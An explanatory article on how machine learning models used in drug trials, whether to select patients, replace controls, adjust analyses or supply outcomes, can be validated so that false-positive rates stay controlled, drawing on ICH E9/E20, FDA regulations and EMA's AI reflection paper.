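# Validating machine learning components used in clinical trial design and analysis

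## How a drug trial reaches a conclusion and where machine learning enters

In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a treatment, give others a comparison treatment or an inert placebo, and compare the outcomes. Drug companies generally need such trials before they can sell a new medicine, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge the results. Many of the rules for trials are meant to keep researchers from concluding that a drug works when it does not.

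In machine learning, a computer derives a forecasting rule, or model, from past examples. Sponsors, the companies that pay for and run trials, now use models to choose which patients enter a trial, to stand in for patients on placebo, to make the final analysis more precise and to supply the outcomes themselves. Checking a model's forecasts against the facts is not enough to validate it for one of these jobs because, depending on the job, a trial can reach a sound conclusion with a poor model or an unsound one with a fairly good model. Validation should therefore check, for each use, whether the trial's conclusion stays valid when the model is wrong.

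### One trial from start to finish

A hypothetical trial tests a pill for a skin disease. On placebo, about 30% of patients have clear skin within twelve weeks, and the sponsor hopes the drug raises that to 40%. The sponsor recruits 960 patients, and a computer randomly assigns 480 to the drug and 480 to placebo. These groups are the trial's two arms. The trial is double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which pill. After twelve weeks, 178 patients in the drug arm have clear skin (37%), against 144 in the placebo arm (30%).

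The placebo arm is there because patients get better, or seem to, for reasons unrelated to the drug. FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), a section of the agency's regulations, lists spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation as examples. These affect both arms, so the difference between the arms should reflect the drug, though it could also be due to chance, which the statistical test addresses.

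The test starts from the null hypothesis, here the assumption that the drug makes no difference to anyone. If that were true, the 322 patients who cleared up would have cleared up on either pill, and chance decided only how many of them landed in each arm. On average it would be 161. A statistician can have a computer repeat the random assignment many thousands of times and count how often the drug arm ends up with 178 or more. It happens in about 1.2% of the repetitions. That figure is the p-value: the probability of a result at least this favourable if the null hypothesis holds. (It is not the probability that the drug is useless, which would also depend on how plausible the drug was to begin with.)

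Whether 1.2% is small enough depends on a threshold that the sponsor sets before the trial. The threshold limits the probability of a type I error, which is concluding that a treatment works when it does not. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) that regulators in many countries share, gives 5% or less as the convention. Sponsors usually split that between the two directions in which a drug can differ from placebo, which leaves 2.5% for a false finding of benefit. The skin trial's 1.2% is below that limit.

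The opposite mistake, missing a real effect, is a type II error, and power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size. ICH puts the conventional type II error rate at 10% to 20%, so power is normally 80% to 90%. The skin trial has roughly 90% power to detect a rise from 30% to 40% with 960 patients, but would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it with 240.

The trial passes the test, but how well the drug works is still uncertain. The observed gain is 7 percentage points, less than the sponsor hoped for, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 13. A regulator would want to know whether a gain near the bottom of that range is worth having.

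### Why chance assigns the patients

Suppose the doctors had chosen who got the new pill. Half the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease, and 45% of the mild cases and 15% of the severe cases clear up whichever pill they take. If the doctors steered milder cases towards the drug, so that two thirds of the drug arm had mild disease but only one third of the placebo arm did, 35% of patients would clear up on a worthless drug and 25% on placebo. That is the full ten-point gain the sponsor was hoping for, and the p-value would be below 0.001.

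A statistician who knows how severe each patient's illness is can correct for severity by comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe. With a dozen relevant traits, the correction usually requires a model of how they jointly affect recovery, and the result is only as reliable as that model. This kind of adjustment cannot reliably correct for traits that nobody measured.

Random assignment removes this problem because the computer's choice has nothing to do with severity or anything else about the patient. ICH can therefore describe the resulting arms as tending to be alike in the factors that affect outcome, "known and unknown". In any single trial, one arm may still get more of the mild cases by luck, but the p-value already allows for this because the thousands of repeated assignments include the lopsided ones. The comparison needs no model of what causes the disease or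 which patients were likely to recover anyway, because the calculation rests on the random assignment, which the researchers carried out themselves.

Events after random assignment can still bias the comparison between the arms. If patients who feel no benefit quit the drug arm and the analysis drops them, the remaining patients are no longer a random half of the patients enrolled. ICH therefore favours the intention-to-treat principle, under which the analysis counts every patient in their assigned arm, whether or not they took the treatment.

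Even then, someone has to decide what to count. *Estimands and Sensitivity Analyses in clinical trials*, an introduction from the trial contractor ICON, describes common problems such as patients who stop treatment, take a rescue medicine or die before anyone can measure the outcome. Suppose fifty people in the drug arm of the skin trial stopped taking the pill after a month and cleared their skin with a steroid cream. If the trial counts them as successes, it estimates the effect of prescribing the pill, whatever patients do next. If it counts them as failures, it estimates the effect on clearing up without other help. Both effects are worth knowing, and the estimates can be quite different. The exact treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate, including in whom and on what outcome, is called the estimand. In November 2019, ICH added a framework for choosing estimands to its statistical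 guideline.

### Confirmatory trials and early looks

The p-value in the skin trial is valid only because the sponsor chose the question before seeing the results. If an analyst later found a 15-point gain among women under forty, that would be a lead to follow up in another trial, because with enough subgroups to search, some group will show a gain like that even if the drug does nothing.

ICH applies this distinction throughout drug development. In an exploratory trial, researchers may change the design as results accumulate and may choose their hypothesis after seeing the data, so the trial cannot serve as formal proof of efficacy. A confirmatory trial, also called pivotal, tests a hypothesis that the sponsor stated in advance. One trial can contain both kinds of analysis if the protocol, the document that sets out the trial's plan, makes clear which is which. Fitting a machine learning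 model is inherently exploratory because it means searching data for patterns and keeping the ones that work. A sponsor that wants to use a model in a confirmatory trial therefore ordinarily finishes the search before the trial's results come in.

Trials can take years, and sponsors often want to look at the results before the end. Any comparison of the arms before the trial is complete is an interim analysis. Each look adds another chance of a false positive, so the protocol has to set out the planned looks and a method that keeps the overall type I error within its limit. The results may also leak. Doctors who learn that the drug is ahead may enrol different patients or assess their current patients more generously.

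Trials usually address the leak with an independent data monitoring committee. Its members, who include clinicians and statisticians, see the results by arm and recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. ICH wants the investigators to hear only the decision. The committee's task is harder in a trial with an adaptive design. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft ICH guideline that FDA published for comment, defines an adaptive design as one with planned changes that depend on interim results. Such a trial might drop one of two doses halfway through or enlarge its sample.

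### Who sets the rules

The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses them. ICH writes guidelines so that companies don't have to run different trials for different regulators, but it does not approve drugs. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Rantell, Koch and Bretz, 2025) dates ICH's founding to 1990, with members from Europe, Japan and the United States, and outlines how a guideline is developed. A member or observer proposes a topic, an informal group writes a concept paper, and an expert working group then does the detailed work. The FDA and the EMA each issue the finished text as their own guidance. For example, the EMA publishes the 1998 E9 guideline and its addendum under the title *ICH E9 statistical principles for clinical trials*.

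Under FDA regulations, guidance of this kind binds neither the public nor the agency (FDA, 2019). In *Guidances*, its public index of these documents, the FDA asks readers to treat them as recommendations unless they cite a specific legal requirement. A sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the FDA must refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would allow qualified experts to fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA regulation lists the characteristics of such a study: a clear objective, a described method of analysis, a valid comparison with a control, patients who really have the disease, an assignment method that makes the groups comparable, safeguards against bias, a reliable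 way of assessing response, and an adequate analysis of the results. Assignment is "ordinarily" by randomisation when the control patients are in the same study. The head of the FDA's drug centre can waive any of these criteria for a particular study. Neither the statute nor the regulation contains the 2.5% threshold, which comes from convention and guidance, though a sponsor who ignored it would need a strong justification.

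The number of trials the standard requires is now disputed. The statute refers to investigations in the plural, but since 1997 it has also let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on a related disease or on similar drugs. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, made one trial plus confirmatory evidence the agency's normal expectation. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biologics. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had already been the most common number of studies behind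 a new approval since 2017.

Europe is more reluctant to rely on a single trial. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from December 2026, the EMA has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but only where the study is "exceptionally compelling" and the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than the usual 5% level requires. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

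The unease comes partly from the arithmetic. A drug that does nothing will pass a single trial at the 2.5% threshold one time in 40, but it will pass two independent trials only one time in 1,600. When there is only one trial, confirmatory evidence has to make up some of that difference. A second trial protects only against errors that arise separately in each trial, so if both rely on the same faulty machine learning model, they may well go wrong together.

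### Where a model can enter

Suppose the skin-disease sponsor has records of 25,000 past patients that include age, severity, photographs, and whether the skin cleared within twelve weeks. A computer uses 20,000 of these records, the training data, to adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its forecasts match what happened to those patients as closely as possible. A model can do this partly by memorising quirks of the training data, so the developers hold back the other 5,000 records as test data and score its forecasts on those. A good score is evidence that the model will forecast well for patients like those in the test data, but it is weaker evidence for patients in another country or five years later.

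A locked model is one whose weights, inputs, software and thresholds are fixed. Without a lock, the developers might retrain the model halfway through the trial, and patient 10 and patient 900 would get their forecasts from different versions of it.

Sponsors have four main uses for such a model, and each bears on a different requirement in the FDA regulation.

| Use of the model | What it would do in the skin trial | Requirement it bears on | If the model is wrong |
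|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Pick out patients whose skin is unlikely to clear on placebo, so that a drug effect shows up more easily | Suitable selection of patients | Is the finding false, or is it true of a different group of people? |
| Replacing or supplementing controls | Weight the records of past patients, or forecast how each treated patient would have done on placebo, so that fewer people need a placebo | Valid comparison with a control | Can an error in the forecast pass for an effect of the drug? |
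| Adjusting the analysis | Forecast each patient's outcome from data taken before randomisation, and let the analysis take the forecast into account | Adequate analysis of results | Does the p-value mislead, or does the trial just gain less precision? |
| Supplying outcomes | Judge from photographs whose skin has cleared, or predict the week-12 result at week 4 | Reliable assessment of response | Do the mistakes fall equally on both arms? |

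One model could do several of these jobs. A forecast of how a patient would fare on placebo can help decide whether to enrol that patient, serve as an adjustment in the analysis, or replace a placebo patient. The model's weights and test score would be the same in each role, but the harm from a bad forecast could be very different. For this reason, under the FDA's draft framework for AI models, sponsors define a model's specific role before they assess it.

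## Type I error control: what regulators require and why

Whatever a model does in a trial, regulators will ask whether it can raise the probability of a type I error above the allowed limit. In its draft E20 guideline on adaptive designs, ICH calls control of false positives an "essential element of regulatory decision-making". The usual argument is that ineffective drugs harm patients, sponsors profit from positive results, and reviewers cannot see every choice behind an analysis. Regulators therefore can't rely on spotting individual false positives and must require designs that rarely produce them.

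### Does the argument hold?

An ineffective drug can have side effects, cost money and keep patients from a treatment that works. Rejecting a good drug harms patients too, though nobody can identify the people it would have helped. The usual argument for guarding more strictly against wrong approvals is that a wrong rejection is easier to undo. A sponsor that believes in its drug can run another trial, whereas the maker of a useless drug already on the market has little reason to test it against placebo again. This argument is weaker for rare diseases, where there may not be enough patients for another trial, and for fatal ones, where patients cannot wait for it.

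The profit motive can bias a sponsor's analysis without fraud, because a team that has spent ten years on a drug will tend to find good reasons for the analysis that favours it. Sponsors can lose money on a drug that doesn't work, through lawsuits or insurers that refuse to pay, but those losses come years later and only if someone finds out. A limit on false positives would be useful even if sponsors were disinterested, because some occur by chance, but the profit motive is a reason for regulators to enforce it.

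Reviewers see the protocol and usually each patient's data, but they cannot see unreported analyses or the analysis the sponsor would have chosen if the results had been different. That choice matters because an error rate describes a whole procedure over many hypothetical trials, including those with different results. Machine learning makes this problem worse because a developer may train several hundred versions of a model and submit one.

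So the argument supports a limit that the sponsor builds into the design, but it does not determine how strict the limit should be. The limit applies to the share of ineffective drugs that pass, so the share of successes that are false also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose sponsors test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, with 90% power and a 2.5% limit. About 90 effective drugs pass, and so do about 22 of the 900 ineffective ones, so about one success in five is false. If half of the drugs worked, fewer than 3% of the successes would be false.

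Critics are right that the 2.5% limit is arbitrary, since nothing in statistics favours it over 2% or 3%. One could argue for a looser limit where a disease is fatal and has no treatment, or where earlier evidence makes the drug very plausible. Bayesian methods can build such evidence into the analysis. Raising the limit to 5% would let a trial with 90% power recruit nearly a fifth fewer patients, and would let twice as many ineffective drugs pass. That may sometimes be worthwhile, but the sponsor has to agree the limit with the regulator before the results come in. Otherwise, any sponsor with a p-value of 3% could argue for a 3% limit.

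### How a trial exceeds the limit

If a sponsor looks at the results for an ineffective drug five times, at equal intervals, and declares a difference as soon as one look reaches the two-sided 5% level, the chance of a false finding is about 14%, or roughly 7% in the drug's favour. With five separate trials, the chance of at least one false finding would be 23%. Repeated looks raise the chance less because each later look includes the patients from earlier ones.

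Searching through subgroups also inflates the type I error rate. If an analyst tests ten subgroups that share no patients, each at the one-sided 2.5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

A less obvious way to inflate the type I error is to change the sample size. ICH warns in the E20 draft that adjusting it to the interim effect can more than double the type I error if the final analysis ignores the adjustment. The reason is easier to see with z-scores. A z-score is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the drug does nothing, z-scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they exceed 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. The skin trial's z-score was about 2.3.

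Now suppose a worthless drug has had a lucky first stage, with a z-score of 1.9. If the second stage is as large as the first, the pooled result will end above 1.96 about 19% of the time. If it is only a sixteenth as large, the figure is about 32%, because there are too few new patients to dilute the early luck. After an unlucky first stage the sponsor does the opposite and recruits so many new patients that they swamp the old ones. A sponsor that always chose the most favourable size, with no upper limit, would raise the type I error from 2.5% to about 6.2%. (The exact worst case is 2.5% plus a quarter of e to the power −1.96²/2.)

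An algorithm that assigns patients can also raise the type I error rate. In response-adaptive randomisation, new patients are more likely to join the arm that has done better. If later patients are also healthier, or general care improves, the favoured arm gets a larger share of the patients with better prospects, and an ineffective drug can look effective. ICH treats this as perhaps the most worrying feature of such designs.

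### Stopping boundaries and closed testing

A sponsor that wants five looks at the data must set a stricter threshold for each one to keep the overall two-sided type I error at 5%. The Pocock boundary requires a z-score of about 2.41 at every look instead of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the fifth look, so the trial stops early only for a very strong result, and the final threshold is close to the usual 1.96. ICH wants the protocol to fix the boundaries in advance, but it accepts methods that let the timing of a look shift a little, for instance to suit the committee's calendar.

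Many trials can also stop for futility, when success has become unlikely. Some of these trials would otherwise have ended as false positives, so a sponsor that commits to stopping them could use a slightly less strict threshold for success and still keep the type I error rate at 2.5%. If it then ignores the rule, the error rate exceeds 2.5%. ICH therefore generally recommends nonbinding futility rules, where the sponsor does not relax the threshold and the committee can use its judgement about whether to stop.

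Multiplicity is the increase in the chance of a false positive when a trial tests several hypotheses. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 2.5% error limit by the number of tests. Closed testing is less conservative. Suppose the skin trial compares two doses with placebo and gets p-values of 1.0% and 2.0%. The sponsor first tests the combined hypothesis that neither dose works, and rejects it if either p-value is at most 1.25%. If it is rejected, the sponsor can claim success for any dose whose own p-value is at most 2.5%. Here both doses succeed, whereas the Bonferroni correction alone would have passed only the dose with a p-value of 1.0%.

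The general rule is that a sponsor may reject a hypothesis only if it also rejects, at 2.5%, every combination of hypotheses that includes it. If the drug does nothing at some doses or in some subgroups, the hypotheses about those doses or subgroups are true. To make any false claim, the sponsor has to reject the combination of exactly those true hypotheses. That combination is also true, and the sponsor tests it at 2.5%, so a false claim happens in at most 2.5% of trials.

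### Combining two stages

Group sequential boundaries control type I error across interim analyses, and closed testing controls it across multiple hypotheses, when the sponsor has specified those analyses and hypotheses in advance. A stagewise combination test maintains control even if someone redesigns the second stage of the trial after seeing the results of the first.

Suppose the skin trial has two stages with different patients in each, and the protocol gives the stages equal weight. The first stage has a z-score of 1.2 and the second, calculated from the new patients alone, has 1.7. Neither passes 1.96. The inverse-normal test adds them and divides by √2, which is the standard deviation of the sum of two independent z-scores. The result is 2.05, so the trial succeeds. The general formula is √w₁·z₁ + √w₂·z₂, where the two weights add up to 1. (The name refers to converting each stage's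 p-value back into a z-score.)

Suppose that, between the stages, an opaque machine learning model used all the first-stage data to set how many more patients to recruit, at which hospitals and with how severe a disease. The test works in the same way. If the drug does nothing, the random assignment of the new patients makes the second z-score a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever happened in the first stage and whichever design the model chose. The model cannot use the first-stage data to forecast that z-score, because the score depends on random assignments that the computer has not yet made. The two scores are therefore independent, and their weighted sum exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials. A bad model might lead the trial to recruit too few patients, or the wrong ones, and so reduce its power, but it would not raise the type I error.

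Preset weights make the test somewhat less efficient. If the model triples the size of the second stage, the weights don't change, so each second-stage patient counts for only about 58% as much as a first-stage patient. Weighting the stages by their actual sizes would count all patients equally, but the weights would then depend on the first-stage result, which is how the type I error rate climbed towards 6.2%.

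Preset weights can also help control Type I error in response-adaptive randomisation. ICH suggests changing the assignment ratio at only one or a few interim analyses and combining the stages afterwards with those weights. The ratio is constant within each stage, so a trend over time affects both arms alike.

The guarantee fails if the first-stage data reveal something about the second-stage result. In a survival trial, for example, patients who enrolled in the first stage and are still alive at the interim analysis may die in the second, and their deaths count toward that stage's result. A model can use their scans to partly predict which arm will have more deaths. If that prediction influences how long the trial runs, the second z-score is no longer an independent draw. The type I error can then rise even with a combination test, as ICH warns, and would rise more with a more accurate model.

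ICH offers sponsors several ways to control Type I error. They can strictly follow a fixed rule that uses only the primary outcome. They can group patients into stages by when they enrolled and set each stage's follow-up time or number of deaths in advance. Or they can plan for a larger number of deaths from the start, with an option to stop early.

A combination test also controls type I error only for the hypothesis it tests, which in the example is that the drug has no effect in anyone. If the model narrows enrolment to a subgroup and the sponsor wants to claim a benefit for that subgroup, the sponsor has to add closed testing over candidate subgroups named in the protocol. If the model discovers a new subgroup in the first-stage data, the simplest valid approach is to test the drug in that subgroup using only the second-stage patients.

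### Proof, large samples and simulation

The argument for preset weights is a proof that covers every adaptation rule and every placebo response rate, provided that the stagewise z-scores are valid. The re-randomisation calculation for the skin trial's p-value is also a proof, and it relies only on the random assignment.

Many ordinary tests control type I error only in large samples. Suppose a trial measures blood pressure, and the analyst estimates its standard deviation from the trial's own data and compares the test statistic with 1.96. The standard deviation is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that is not of interest but affects the error rate. The true type I error is 4.3% with five patients per arm and 2.6% with fifty. The t-test corrects this exactly if the measurements are normally distributed. Many models and outcomes have no exact correction, so the sponsor has to show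 that the sample is large enough.

Whether an approximation is adequate can also depend on the hypothesis being tested. ICH accepts an ordinary analysis after some sample size changes based only on blinded data, which do not show who received which treatment. Its example is a reasonably large trial testing whether a drug is better than the control on a continuous outcome. It warns that the same analysis can inflate the Type I error rate in a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The null hypothesis in that trial assumes a real difference between the arms, which widens the spread of the blinded data, so those data contain a little information about the result.

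For some complex designs nobody has a proof of either kind, so sponsors estimate the Type I error rate by simulating thousands of trials. A simulated rate of 2.4% applies only to the scenarios the sponsor simulated, and ICH notes that even for the simplest designs no one can simulate every possible value of the nuisance parameters. ICH expects extra justification for designs that depend on simulation.

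A trial can have proven type I error control at one step and only approximate control at another. In a combination test, control is proven for the step that combines the stages, but if the second stage has only twenty patients, the normal approximation for its z-score may be poor. A sponsor that claims "strict control" should be able to show it for each step.

### The size of the effect

A trial can keep its type I error at 2.5% and still exaggerate how well the drug works. Trials that stop early tend to do so when the results are unusually good, and picking the better of two doses exaggerates the benefit in a similar way. If both doses clear the skin of 37% of patients and 240 people have taken each one, the dose that looks better will have an observed rate about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. ICH notes that some exaggeration remains even if the dose is selected on a different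 measurement that predicts the main outcome, so choosing a dose by a model's early forecast would not avoid the problem.

Regulators weigh the size of a drug's effect against its risks. In the E20 draft, ICH expects the main estimate to have little or no bias and the confidence interval to contain the true effect as often as its confidence level states. It prefers adjusted estimates where methods for them exist. It also cautions that if a sponsor enlarges a trial after an interim analysis, the result can be statistically significant with a smaller effect than the sponsor planned for, and that the sponsor must judge whether such an effect would matter to patients.

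### The guidance and the dispute over it

FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) is the guidance in force in the United States. It finalized a 2018 draft and replaced guidance from 2010 (Mezher, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive Trial Designs*, 2019). The final version clarified how far sponsors must specify adaptation rules in advance (FDAnews, *FDA Finalizes Adaptive Clinical Trial Design Guidance*, 2019), and it lets a monitoring committee's recommendations depart from the planned algorithm.

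ICH began work on a shared guideline with a concept paper in the same month, November 2019. Its members endorsed the draft, E20, on 25 June 2025, and FDA issued it that September, marked "Not for implementation". ICH states that the draft does not replace regional guidance. E20 does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list it among the guidelines that moved forward at the June 2026 assembly, and the November announcement covered in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* concerned drug stability.

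The EMA received 22 comments on the draft (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Drug companies and industry statisticians both complained that sponsors would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one. EFPIA, the federation of European drug companies, argued in EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026) that sponsors should also have to justify designs without interim looks, since such trials may continue long after they should have stopped. The complaint is fair for stopping boundaries, which statisticians understand well and can calculate exactly, but much less convincing for a design whose error rate the sponsor knows only from simulation.

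EFPIA also objected to the term "anticipated" rule, which ICH uses because it generally wants committees to be free to depart from the plan. In ICH's example, a trial planned to continue with the more effective of two doses, but the doses turn out to work about equally well and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The committee should then be able to choose the lower dose. EFPIA argues that a test that stays valid under any decision may be so conservative that the adaptive design loses the efficiency it was meant to provide.

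If a sponsor follows a locked machine learning model's rule exactly, it can use a more powerful test designed for that rule, but the type I error guarantee would no longer hold once the committee overrode the model for safety reasons. Preset weights avoid this problem but lose some power. They seem the better default for a model whose decisions nobody can fully anticipate. ACRO, which represents the contractors that run trials, asked ICH to address machine learning-assisted modelling in the guideline and to hold it to the same standards of pre-specification and statistical rigour.

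## Pre-specification: what it means to fix a model in advance

A trial's type I error rate has a definite value only if the sponsor would have followed the same rules whatever the results. To meet that condition, the sponsor pre-specifies the trial by writing down its design, rules and analysis before anyone sees the data that could influence them. This is harder for a machine learning model than for a formula, because "the model" can mean a file of weights, the procedure that produced the weights, or a rule for changing them as patients enrol.

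### Registration, blinding and reproducibility

Registration puts a trial on a public list, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, usually with its main outcome and planned size. Outsiders can then notice if the sponsor abandons the trial or swaps the outcome, but an entry is usually too brief to fix the analysis in advance. In May 2019, Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues found 316 registered trials of AI systems, as they report in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). Seven had published results, and only one of them supplied a protocol.

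Blinding hides who received which treatment, which limits what an analyst can learn from the data. A blinded analyst may still have no analysis plan, and a sponsor can pre-specify every detail of a trial in which patients and doctors know the assignments.

Reproducibility means that someone else can run the same code on the same data and get the same answer. A result can be exactly reproducible even if the analyst tried fifty models and reported only the one with the smallest p-value.

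### Rules a committee may override

ICH's draft E20 guideline, which FDA published for comment, applies pre-specification to adaptive trials. Before the trial starts, the sponsor should specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the statistical methods, the steps that protect the trial's integrity, and the anticipated rule for each adaptation. How strictly the committee reviewing the interim results must follow that rule depends on the statistical method. Some methods, such as a combination test with preset weights, stay valid whatever the committee decides. For these, ICH wants the plan to acknowledge that the committee may depart from the rule and to outline what might lead it to do so. Other methods are valid only if the committee follows the rule exactly, and the protocol should document why following it matters.

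Suppose the skin trial has a futility rule that calls for stopping halfway if the z-score is below 1. If the committee always follows the rule, the sponsor can lower the final threshold from 1.96 to about 1.85 and keep the type I error rate at 2.5%. If the committee always continues anyway, the lower threshold raises the error rate to 3.2%.

An anticipated rule is still worth writing down, because the sponsor needs it to calculate the trial's power and the committee needs to understand it before using it. This kind of rule can suit a model that only advises the committee. If the analysis depends on following the model's output exactly, the protocol should also say what happens when an input is missing or a server fails, since either could force a decision that the rule doesn't cover.

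### Weights, recipes and update rules

A sponsor can fix a model at three levels, and the type I error has a different safeguard at each.

| What the sponsor fixes | What the protocol should state | What protects the type I error |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (a locked model) | The weights file; the inputs and their preparation; the handling of missing inputs; the threshold; the software version; a random seed if the output involves chance | Random assignment, because the weights owe nothing to the trial's results |
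| The training recipe, with weights learned from trial data | The candidate inputs; the type of model and tuning method; the handling of missing values; the way the recipe sets a threshold; the software version; the split of patients and the seed | Sample splitting, cross-fitting, or a re-randomisation test that repeats the whole recipe |
| The update rule for a model that changes during the trial | All of the recipe's details; the timing of updates; the data each update may use; who runs it; a fallback if it fails | A combination test with preset weights, or strict adherence to a rule whose error rate the sponsor has established |

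Even when a model is locked, small omissions in the protocol can change who enters the trial. Suppose the skin model forecasts each patient's chance of clearing up on placebo, and the trial admits only patients below 30%. If a photograph is missing, the software might insert an average value, use a version of the model that needs no photograph, or reject the patient, and each choice admits different people. A new version of a software library can move a forecast from 29.9% to 30.1%, excluding the patient. The protocol can identify the weights by a checksum, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly differ if any weight does.

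Locking a model prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the results, but does not make it accurate. If the locked skin model admits the wrong patients, random assignment still gives a valid comparison among those it admits. If the sponsor uses a locked model's forecasts in place of a placebo arm, a five-point error in the average forecast becomes a five-point error in the estimated effect of the drug.

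A training recipe can be pre-specified even though the model's weights come from the trial's own data. Ordinary analyses also estimate quantities from trial data. A t-test, for example, estimates a standard deviation, and statisticians accept this because the formula is chosen in advance and the test allows for the estimation. A recipe is a longer formula, and it counts as pre-specified only if a computer can run it from start to finish without anyone making a choice.

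One such choice is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It can determine the model's starting weights and the split of patients. If the significance threshold is 2.5% and different seeds give p-values between 2.1% and 2.9%, a sponsor that is free to choose the seed can choose one that makes the trial succeed. Naming the seed in advance prevents this, but averaging over many splits is better because the result then hardly depends on the seed.

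### Leakage in a trial of eight patients

The glossary of EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) defines data leakage as the direct or indirect flow of information from the test data to the environment where developers build the model. A small example trial shows the harm this can do. Eight patients take either an ineffective drug or placebo, and doctors score their skin after twelve weeks, with lower scores being better.

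| Half of the trial | Disease | Score on drug | Score on placebo | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A | Severe | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| B | Mild | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| B | Severe | 12 | 16 | 4 |

The sponsor's recipe finds the type of disease in which the drug works better, then estimates the gain in those patients. When run on all eight patients, it finds an average gain of 1 point in mild disease and 3 points in severe disease, so it picks severe disease and reports a gain of 3. The drug actually does nothing. The severe group had better results by chance, and the recipe used those same results both to choose the group and to estimate the gain.

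In sample splitting, one set of patients trains the model and a different set tests it. The recipe learns from half A, where mild disease looks better, by 4 points to 2. The sponsor then looks only at mild disease in half B, where the patient on the drug did 2 points worse. Chance results in half A don't affect those in half B, so over many repetitions the estimate would average zero, as it should. However, the patients in half A contribute nothing to the final estimate.

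Cross-fitting uses both halves for testing by swapping their roles. The recipe also learns from half B, where it picks severe disease, and the sponsor tests that choice in half A, which shows a gain of 2. Averaging this with the −2 from the first test gives zero, though the average would rarely be exactly zero in a real trial. Larger trials often use five or ten parts instead of two, and the model tested on each part is trained on all the others.

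The two estimates are not independent, because one uses the patients in half B to test a choice and the other uses them to make one. A p-value that ignores this can be wrong. The safest remedy here is the re-randomisation test from the skin trial, which reassigns the patients thousands of times and reruns the entire procedure, including the splits, each time. If the drug makes no difference to anyone, this keeps the type I error within 2.5%, whatever the model.

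Sponsors also cross-fit forecasts of patients' outcomes, so that each patient's forecast comes from a model trained without that patient's outcome. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model trained on all eight patients, but not given their treatment assignments, could memorise their scores and return each one as that patient's forecast. Subtracting the forecasts would then leave zero for everybody, and the observed 2-point difference between the arms would disappear. This kind of leak would hide the benefit of an effective drug, but it wouldn't make a worthless one look effective. That can happen when the model is also given the assignments, as it did with the recipe.

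Leaks can be much harder to spot than these. If developers rescale patients' ages using the average of the whole dataset before splitting it, the training set contains information about the test set. EMA therefore strongly encourages splitting the data early, before any such processing. It also warns of patients who appear unnoticed in two databases, features shared across a sponsor's protocols, and developers who already know roughly how earlier studies turned out. After tuning, developers should use the test data once. If the model does badly and they revise it, they need a completely new test set.

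### EMA's locking rules

For pivotal trials, EMA says the sponsor should freeze all models and the steps that prepare their data, and document them in the statistical analysis plan, before unblinding and before database lock, when the sponsor closes the trial's data to further changes. Once someone has opened the dataset, any change the sponsor did not pre-specify makes the results "post hoc and hence not suited for confirmatory evidence generation". EMA also states that "incremental learning approaches", in which a model keeps learning as data arrive, "are not accepted". A sponsor that wants to modify a model during the trial has to go to the regulator to amend the analysis plan.

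The deadline is defensible for controlling type I error, even though the sponsor holds nearly all the outcomes by then. If the drug has no effect on any patient, the pooled outcomes would be the same under any random assignment, so a sponsor could not use them to favour the drug. This protection weakens if the pooled data reveal which patients received the drug, for instance through a rash that only the drug causes.

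If a model could strongly affect the regulator's decision, for example when it bears on the trial's main outcome, EMA also wants the sponsor to test it beforehand on newly collected data from a setting or population like the one where it will be used. This protects against leakage better than any split of old records, because the outcomes did not exist when the developers trained the model.

These rules fit locked weights well but recipes less well, because EMA defines a frozen model as one whose parameters are final, and a recipe that uses outcomes by arm can only produce its weights after unblinding. A sponsor could argue that the rules exclude only "non-prespecified" changes, and that an ordinary regression also estimates its coefficients after unblinding. That reading seems reasonable, but a sponsor would be unwise to rely on it without asking EMA first.

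The reflection paper is not a formal guideline. EMA received 1,342 comments on the draft and, as RAPS reported, left requests for more prescriptive detail to later guidelines. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) says that guidance for specific stages of drug development was still being prepared and that companies had begun to discuss outcome prediction and patient selection with regulators.

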